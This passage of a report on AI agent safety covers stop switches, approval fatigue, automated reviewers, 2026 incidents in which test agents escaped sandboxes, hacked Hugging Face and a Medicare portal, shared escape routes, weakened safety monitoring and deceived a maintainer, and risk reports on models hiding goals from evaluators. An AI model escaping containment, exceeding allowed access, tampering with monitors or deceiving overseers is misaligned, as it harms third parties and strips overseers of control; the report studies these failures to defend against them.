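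Clearing the memory is the most reliable of these methods, but it also discards anything useful the agent has learned, which would defeat the purpose of agents that improve through experience. Shanghai AI Lab found that particular incidents in such an agent's memory can make it less safe. Casper and Mindermann list self-improving agents among the problems with no established solution.

### Stopping and undoing

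Developers widely agree that an agent must not be able to interfere with its off switch. Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system, for instance, forbid agents to disable the "back" key or the function that closes a program. IBM's framework provides a "containment ladder" between letting an agent continue and shutting it down. The operator can first slow the agent's tool calls, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and switch it off permanently only in critical cases. This lets the operator respond to a weak suspicion with less disruption.

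Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can undo them as a unit. Suppose the billing agent changes a price table, recalculates 300 invoices and marks them ready to send. Restoring only the table would leave 300 invoices that no longer match it. An undo stack would save the previous state before each step. To undo the work, it would remove the marks, then restore the invoices, and then restore the table. The agent should send the invoices last, and only after approval, because sending them is the only step that the stack can't reverse.

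Whoever controls the systems that an agent changed must restore them. A model's developer can stop the model but usually has no access to a customer's database. Rollback is also less mature than the off switch. The sources that Casper and Mindermann cite on rollback mostly recommend it, whereas several companies already document ways to stop or redirect an agent.

### What developers disclose

The companion report describes good practice but doesn't count how many products follow it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, came closer by examining 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They read public documents, tried demonstrations where they could, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Their counts include these:

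| Safeguard or evidence of safety | Agents with public documentation, of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

No documented guardrails were found for another nine agents. Each agent had eight safety fields, and 135 of the 240 entries across all agents were empty. Only Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

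Missing documentation doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. A company may run its agent in a sandbox without mentioning it, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents to find out. But developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries, so most companies passed up an easy chance to supply the missing information. A customer deciding whether an agent is safe to connect to a payment system has to rely on the same documents.

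The gaps were largest for the agents with the most freedom. Information was missing from 66 per cent of the safety fields for agents that automate business processes and 60 per cent for those that operate a web browser, against 44 per cent for chat assistants with tools. Two of the five browser agents, from Browser Use and Perplexity, gave users no easy way to step in before the task was finished. Four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, a company could only stop every agent at once, which gives it a reason to hesitate before stopping any.

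Agent products for businesses often leave safeguards to the customer. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval. Neither side has complete information about the deployment, since the vendor doesn't know how customers will use the agent and customers can't inspect the model.

Identification on the web was equally inconsistent. Seven agents had stable, published details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Nearly all 30 agents also depended on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a flaw in one family could affect many companies' agents on the same day. No single customer could detect this kind of common-cause failure by examining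 its own safeguards.

### How often people approve

Approval requires more of users than the other measures do. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's service for building agents lets a person take over and correct the details of an action, which is more useful than simply approving or rejecting it if the agent has chosen the right refund but the wrong amount.

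In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 per cent. These rates alone do not show that users are careless, because if 97 per cent of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent.

Other figures suggest that many users have stopped reading permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about operating system commands. Users do reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they still object when the question seems worth their time. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study that Casper and Mindermann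 cite. Some of them seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance, which is reasonable when the agent is editing a draft but risky when it is changing a live database.

User review can fail partly because of how the prompts are designed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Closer attention from users would not fix such a prompt, but showing them which files would change might help.

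### Experiments on approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without checking it properly. To measure how well people resist it, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

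These people were working in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a real database. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The fall during the session is harder to attribute to the low stakes, because they were the same throughout.

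People did better in another experiment, but still poorly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's requests as they arose approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task, or 40.3 per cent. The two studies used different requests and conditions, so their figures don't give a general rate of human error. In both, however, people often approved actions that the prompt was meant to stop.

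The same experiment also tested rules written beforehand, which blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than live review among the first 94 participants. Only 16 of those participants had written rules, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. To write a rule in advance, a person has to anticipate the request, and most people cannot list everything an agent might try.

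Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. Approval fatigue makes the second person more likely to let a malicious action through. As a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, if a fresh reviewer stops 17 per cent of the dangerous commands they see and a tired one stops 5 per cent, a fresh reviewer who sees only 30 per cent of the dangerous commands stops about as many as a tired one who sees them all (0.30 × 17 = 5.1 per cent). A filter could therefore miss most dangerous commands and do no worse, provided it passed on few enough requests to keep the reviewer fresh. Either way, about 95 per cent of the dangerous commands go ahead, so human approval used this way is a poor last line of defence.

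### An automated reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated reviewer the default for many Claude Code users. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse. The reviewer, another model, checks the rest. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

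This reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, which were designed to be obvious. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions by overeager agents, it missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. It usually recognised the danger in the actions it missed but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to them. In the same way, it might let a billing agent pay refunds because the user had said "sort out the refunds".

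Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

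### Why most alarms are false

Even a good reviewer raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The reviewer catches 9 harmful actions, misses one, and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms is real.

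The table compares this reviewer with some alternatives and includes the rates Anthropic measured for its automated reviewer. That reviewer first runs a fast filter that flags anything doubtful, then a slower check of whatever was flagged.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
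| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone (93.4%, 8.5%) | 9.3 | 8,499 | 1 in 911 |
| Anthropic's two stages together (83%, 0.4%) | 8.3 | 400 | 1 in 49 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises the share of alarms that are real ninefold, while making the reviewer catch every harmful action hardly changes it. Anthropic's slower check has a similar effect to cutting false alarms, removing about 8,100 of them but missing roughly one more harmful action in ten. That is a sensible trade for ordinary coding, where a false alarm interrupts the work and most mistakes can be repaired, but a bad one where a missed action could empty a bank account.

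Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1,009 alarms in the first example would take a reviewer about 250 hours. A reviewer who did no better than the paid testers would stop only about 1.2 of the 9 real ones (9 × 0.136). The actual figure should be higher, because an alarm probably attracts more attention than a routine prompt, but a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

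Limited permissions avoid much of this difficulty because they reduce the number of harmful actions that a reviewer has to recognise. If withholding the live database's password makes 8 of the 10 harmful actions impossible, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the remaining 2 will miss 0.2 on average instead of 1. This improvement adds no extra alarms and doesn't depend on the reviewer staying alert. A reviewer's measured success rate may also not last, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour in the most advanced models are weakening.

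## Containment failures and the changes they prompted, 2026

In 2026, agents from at least three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, entered real computer systems without authorisation, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Most of the known incidents happened during cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. The agent attacks practice targets, and its score helps the developer decide which safeguards the model needs before release. Such an agent is harder to contain than one that handles billing, because its job is to find ways past security.

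### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, where an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in sandboxes with no internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, which let them reach the internet and exchange messages. They then searched other companies' systems for answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

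The test encouraged this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, some of which may have no known solution. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, and copied some private data. They also took full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models.

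OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In June an alert failed to stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but their leaders did not realise that agents had been using it to communicate. The tests resumed, and by 8 July agents were online again.

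OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day the company worked out that its agents were responsible. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the FBI already knew about the intrusion by the time OpenAI noticed it.

### Tests connected to the internet

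In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of containment. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

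This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm. Outsiders helped prevent it, including the maintainer and a member of the public who distrusted some of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 evaluation runs, in which it found three incidents. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began. An outside partner had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four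 runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In August, Anthropic came across transcripts that the first search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

The same kind of fault affected OpenAI's models. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* describes a test on 29 July in which the models attacked a real website that they treated as part of the exercise. They could reach it because Irregular, the company running the test, had left the environment online by mistake. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. When a few testers serve the whole industry, one tester's configuration mistake can cause failures for several developers.

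### The Medicare portal and two October disclosures

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of the public models, to look into public spending on medicines, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports no evidence that the agent reached personal information.

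Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the Australian agency's address for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and ordered an urgent review of how Australia responds to such incidents.

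In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions in tests and in internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Later that month, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Detection times varied widely:

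| Incident | Agents acted | Developer or tester noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's test | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic's earliest known case | January | August or later | More than six months |

### Access wider than the task needed

The agents in UK AISI's test needed the internet to download tools, but their connection also let them contact strangers. Under the principle of least privilege, they would have had access only to the sites that supplied the tools. The institute already used finer-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

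A list of approved websites would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach, because an agent researching medicine spending has good reason to visit a government statistics portal. The agent needed to send the portal only ordinary requests for published figures. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to limit what the agent could send as well as where it could go.

OpenAI's test agents appeared to have much narrower access because their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could use an internal, internet-connected service for installing software. As with Lampson's confined programs, an agent's real access includes whatever it can get a connected program to do for it.

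### Reliance on one barrier

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, so one wrong setting was enough to put the agents online. A second barrier can be simple. For example, if 1 environment in 200 had its internet connection left open, and an automatic check before each test caught 9 in 10 of these errors, only 1 test in 2,000 would start with an open connection, provided that the cause of the first error did not also disable the check.

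The models' own restraint might have acted as a second barrier, but the same mistake, leaving the internet connection open, weakened it. The models had been told they had no internet access, and a model that believed this could mistake a real company for a practice target. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, which it calls motivated reasoning. It also faults them for recklessness, since they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction remains correct even if someone leaves the connection open.

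At OpenAI, the number of agents made a single barrier even weaker. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If the agents are separate, usually only that one escapes, but if they can leave each other notes, all 1,000 may follow. OpenAI's agents did share their discoveries this way, although some read the messages and declined to take part.

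### Alarms nobody acted on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The staff who saw the first signs in May and the leaders who handled the crash in July each had part of the explanation. Knowing only their part, the leaders could reasonably treat the crash as a faulty service, repair it and restart the tests. Somebody needed to know about both the May signs and the July crash, and to have the authority to keep the tests stopped until the company understood why agents were using the service.

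UK AISI responded much better once general network monitoring raised the alarm. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and could end the evaluation themselves. Their response took an hour, but a faster one would have made little difference because the test had already run for about three days with nobody watching it live.

In the Medicare breach, one organisation also had to warn another. OpenAI sent its email 29 days after recording the breach, which was longer than the Australian government took to investigate and announce it. A public inbox that staff check once a day suits reports from human researchers, who seldom describe a break-in that has already happened. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that since one of the best-resourced AI companies could not see what its agents did without dedicated monitoring, organisations should assume they cannot either.

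The October cases at OpenAI concern the monitor itself. If an agent can weaken the monitoring, a lack of alarms is no longer good evidence that nothing is wrong. Anderson's requirement that the checkpoint be tamper-proof applies whether the agent is hostile or has misread an instruction. The developer can meet this requirement by giving agents no credentials for the monitor's settings, so that only a person can change them.

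### Safeguards reduced for testing

Companies normally release models with filters that block dangerous hacking. Testers switch these filters off so that they measure the model's capability rather than the filters' quality. UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all followed this standard practice, but their tests also lacked protections that would not have affected the scores. Before July, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

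OpenAI later estimated that, of its usual safeguards, the automated reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and the monitor in use by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging but somewhat generous, because by then OpenAI knew what to look for and had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. It also assumes that someone would have acted on the alert, which had not happened in June.

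In a further experiment, OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. This reduction does not measure the effect of control measures alone, because the instructions relied on the models' cooperation.

Testers can often remove the filter that refuses to write attacks, since it changes the score, and keep a monitor that stops the agent only when it contacts anything other than the practice target. The monitor doesn't change the score because it lets the agent attack that target. It ends some runs early, but once the agent is attacking another system, the run no longer measures what the tester wanted to know.

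### What the organisations changed

UK AISI announced three changes on 4 August, including tighter internet access and real-time monitoring. Engineers are building finer network controls into the cyber tests, and staff must now justify a connection instead of granting one by default. The monitoring is designed for the evaluations and can flag or block an action outside the test's scope as it happens.

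The third change is to the evaluations. Their designers will assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and will limit in advance what it could do in that case. They will also check that every task can be solved in the intended way. In some of the July runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. This check should help, since OpenAI's agents also went beyond their tasks mainly when they could not solve them. It won't be enough by itself, because some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

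Anthropic made similar changes. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious, now checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also put a modified version, designed so that models would not learn to evade it, into its training environments. Outside testers must keep cyber evaluations offline by default and verify before each one that the test environment is isolated. Before the real test, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

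OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. It has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued after an alert. The new rule is a form of fail-safe default and will cause some unnecessary pauses. An agent can still do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alarms to trigger an automatic shutdown.

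These changes slowed research. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, before anyone knew about the incidents. Anthropic said it had overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outsiders. The engineers had strengthened the systems that held the company's valuable models and customer data, but the agents reached the internet through test environments that held neither.

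### Whether a realistic test needs a live connection

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Insurance Journal that testers have to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what the models can do. Lahav and others suggest some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. If a sealed test makes a model look weaker than it is, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

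Others would keep the tests offline, as software companies have done with malicious programs for a generation. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to "air gap" its test environment, or separate it completely from outside networks. Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber thinks the question of whether to test models online is already partly settled, because developers are doing so whether they intend to or not.

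Testers can replace much of what an internet connection provides with safer substitutes. They can store the tools that agents need, along with copies of manuals and websites, inside the sealed environment, and build imitation companies for the agents to attack. They can't easily imitate the reactions of real people and security teams, but they have no right to experiment on strangers without their consent. To find out whether an agent can deceive a software maintainer, a tester could hire some maintainers and tell them what the test involves.

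A live connection can also make a test less accurate. OpenAI's agents used theirs to look for the answers, so a high score might have reflected cheating instead of hacking skill. A week before its own incident came to light, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Offline tests also have drawbacks, because simulated environments take work to build and go out of date, and a model may recognise that they are simulated. But a model that wrongly believes everything around it is simulated can do far less harm if it has no connection to real systems.

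The organisations have moved towards isolation, some further than others. UK AISI still allows internet access when staff can justify it. In August Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions for outside testers if it and the testers could reliably detect and stop an agent that went out of bounds. By October it had cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut covers all evaluations and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, a condition that, taken literally, it might never meet.

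Taking a test offline does not guarantee containment. OpenAI's test was designed to be offline, and even the sealed environments that Anthropic recommends keep one connection, which links them to the model running on other computers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped review the Hugging Face incident, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they still try to cheat, they will search harder for gaps. This is a reason to train models to stop when a task is impossible, as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to do. Closing the gaps still matters in the meantime, particularly because several of the 2026 incidents required no escape.

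### What a count of incidents can show

An incident proves that a measure failed under particular conditions. It is poor evidence of how often similar measures work, because a blocked action usually causes no damage and attracts no attention. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or 1 in 47,000. In UK AISI's test, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The two rates can't be used to compare the safeguards directly, because Anthropic's total includes runs in which the agent may have had no open connection and no reason to look for one. If only 300 of those runs had offered a real opportunity, the rate among them would have been 1 in 100.

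UK AISI's own figure is also hard to generalise. Some of its agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, so the ten runs were not independent. The institute warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

Anthropic found no case in its recent internal evaluations in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. The sandbox may be strong, or few models may have tried to break out. In UK AISI's July test, none of the agents tried, so the test revealed almost nothing about the strength of its sandbox. To tell these possibilities apart, testers have to record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

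The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look, so a developer that reports none may have good safeguards or may not have searched. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs. The cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 may therefore partly reflect increased searching, and the January case shows that at least one incident had gone unnoticed before then. Outsiders could check only part of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that there may be victims nobody knows about.

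Repeated simulations give better estimates of rates because the tester knows how many opportunities the agent had. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models. A tester who had relied on the earlier models' record would have underestimated how often the new model's safeguards would need to stop such attacks.

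## Risk reports and outside reviews, October 2025 to October 2026

Incidents show how safeguards failed, but developers have to decide whether to use a model before they know what will go wrong. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports estimating the risk from its own models, with its reasons for each estimate. METR has reviewed the reports and usually accepted Anthropic's conclusion while doubting some of the reasons.

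### What a safety case argues

The reports draw on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case begins with a claim that somebody could dispute, such as "The billing agent will not cost customers more than $100,000 this year". The engineers break this claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a test or a known fact about the system. A reader who rejects one of the smaller claims can then see how much of the argument depends on it.

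For an AI agent, the argument can take three forms. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the agent could not cause the harm even without safeguards, perhaps because it loses track of any job longer than an hour. In a control argument, the developer claims that the safeguards would stop an agent that tried. In a trust argument, the developer claims that the agent would not try, because training gave it acceptable goals. Any one would be enough if it were certain, but none is, so developers combine them.

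Inability is the easiest to show for a weak model, and it stops being true as models improve. Suppose a misaligned billing agent has a 2 per cent chance of being skilled enough to cause the harm if nothing stops it, and the company's safeguards would stop half of the agents with that much skill. The chance of harm is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. To keep it there with more capable agents, the safeguards have to stop a growing share:

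| Chance that a misaligned agent is skilled enough | Share the safeguards must stop to keep the risk at 1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 100% | 99% |

A more skilled agent is also harder to stop, so the company has to improve its safeguards just as their job becomes more difficult.

Anthropic could rely more on trust instead, but the evidence that a model is trustworthy depends partly on the model being unable to deceive its testers. Good behaviour in an alignment test means little if the model could have recognised the test and acted accordingly. Catching a model in a trial is weaker evidence that a monitor works if the model was not using its full ability. Each of Anthropic's reports on sabotage and misalignment therefore includes some version of the claim that the model cannot deceive its testers, and many of the other claims depend on it.

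### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, required something like a safety case once its models passed a certain level of ability. The models had not reached that level in 2025, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote such a document for practice, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They knew of no other leading developer that had published one. They called it a risk report because it gave Anthropic's estimate of the existing risk and, unlike a safety case, did not argue that the risk was below a limit set in advance.

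Bowman and colleagues focused on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model. They used "sabotage" to mean misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They considered nine routes to catastrophe, including spoiling safety research, tampering with later models' training data, and distorting decisions inside a government.

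The conclusion rested on three general claims. The first was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The first two claims are about inability and the third is about trust. No general claim covered safeguards such as monitoring, which the authors considered only when they assessed each route.

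METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR fully accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, and mostly agreed with its other two claims. METR's main objection was that a model might act on bad goals without mentioning them in its reasoning, which would make the alignment tests and the monitoring less dependable than Anthropic thought. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

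METR also found a gap in the analysis of two routes, targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoned training data. Anthropic had called these actions too complex for Opus 4 without explaining how it judged their complexity. The difficulty probably depended heavily on Anthropic's precautions, and without them existing systems might have been capable of such sabotage. Safeguards may therefore have mattered more on these routes than the three general claims suggested. METR recommended testing the monitors on models built to misbehave or on incidents already identified.

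The review also led Anthropic to correct a factual error. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's list of objections fell from 23 to 12 over successive drafts. However, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's written answers.

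### Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026 the inability argument had weakened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all of the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and is the first in a series the company planned to publish every three to six months. It describes Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Anthropic still rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

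Anthropic said it would rate serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. It would rate sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, although the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Anthropic's own situation was between these two cases. It used Opus 4.6 heavily for research, training and security, sometimes without a human operator.

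Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others in some tests when instructed to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly.

Anthropic made its detailed case in a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, which rests on four claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict on each:

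| Anthropic's claim | Type of argument | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Trust | Mostly agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Trust | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Inability | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult while the safeguards are in place | Inability and control | Agree |

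One of Anthropic's general claims now included safeguards, but only in combination with the model's limits. Anthropic did not claim that the safeguards would stop a model without those limits.

The "uncertain" verdict affects other rows as well. If Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, an assessment that found no problems would be weak evidence that none existed. METR thought the model might often have known it was being tested, and noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It took this as a sign that other problems might have gone unnoticed.

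METR objected just as strongly to the evidence about Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to establish an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities, and METR did not expect the survey to catch dangerous new skills reliably. Anthropic also told METR privately that one set of published experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about mistakes in the other experiments.

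Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer cannot have this kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model, and the evidence is weak if the model would wait for a better opportunity to cause harm.

METR also wanted Anthropic to state the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. If that assumption were false, part of the case would not hold, because Anthropic's monitors cannot stop a model from sabotaging research at another company.

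### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. The companies shared private information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and an exercise in which a METR staff member had worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses.

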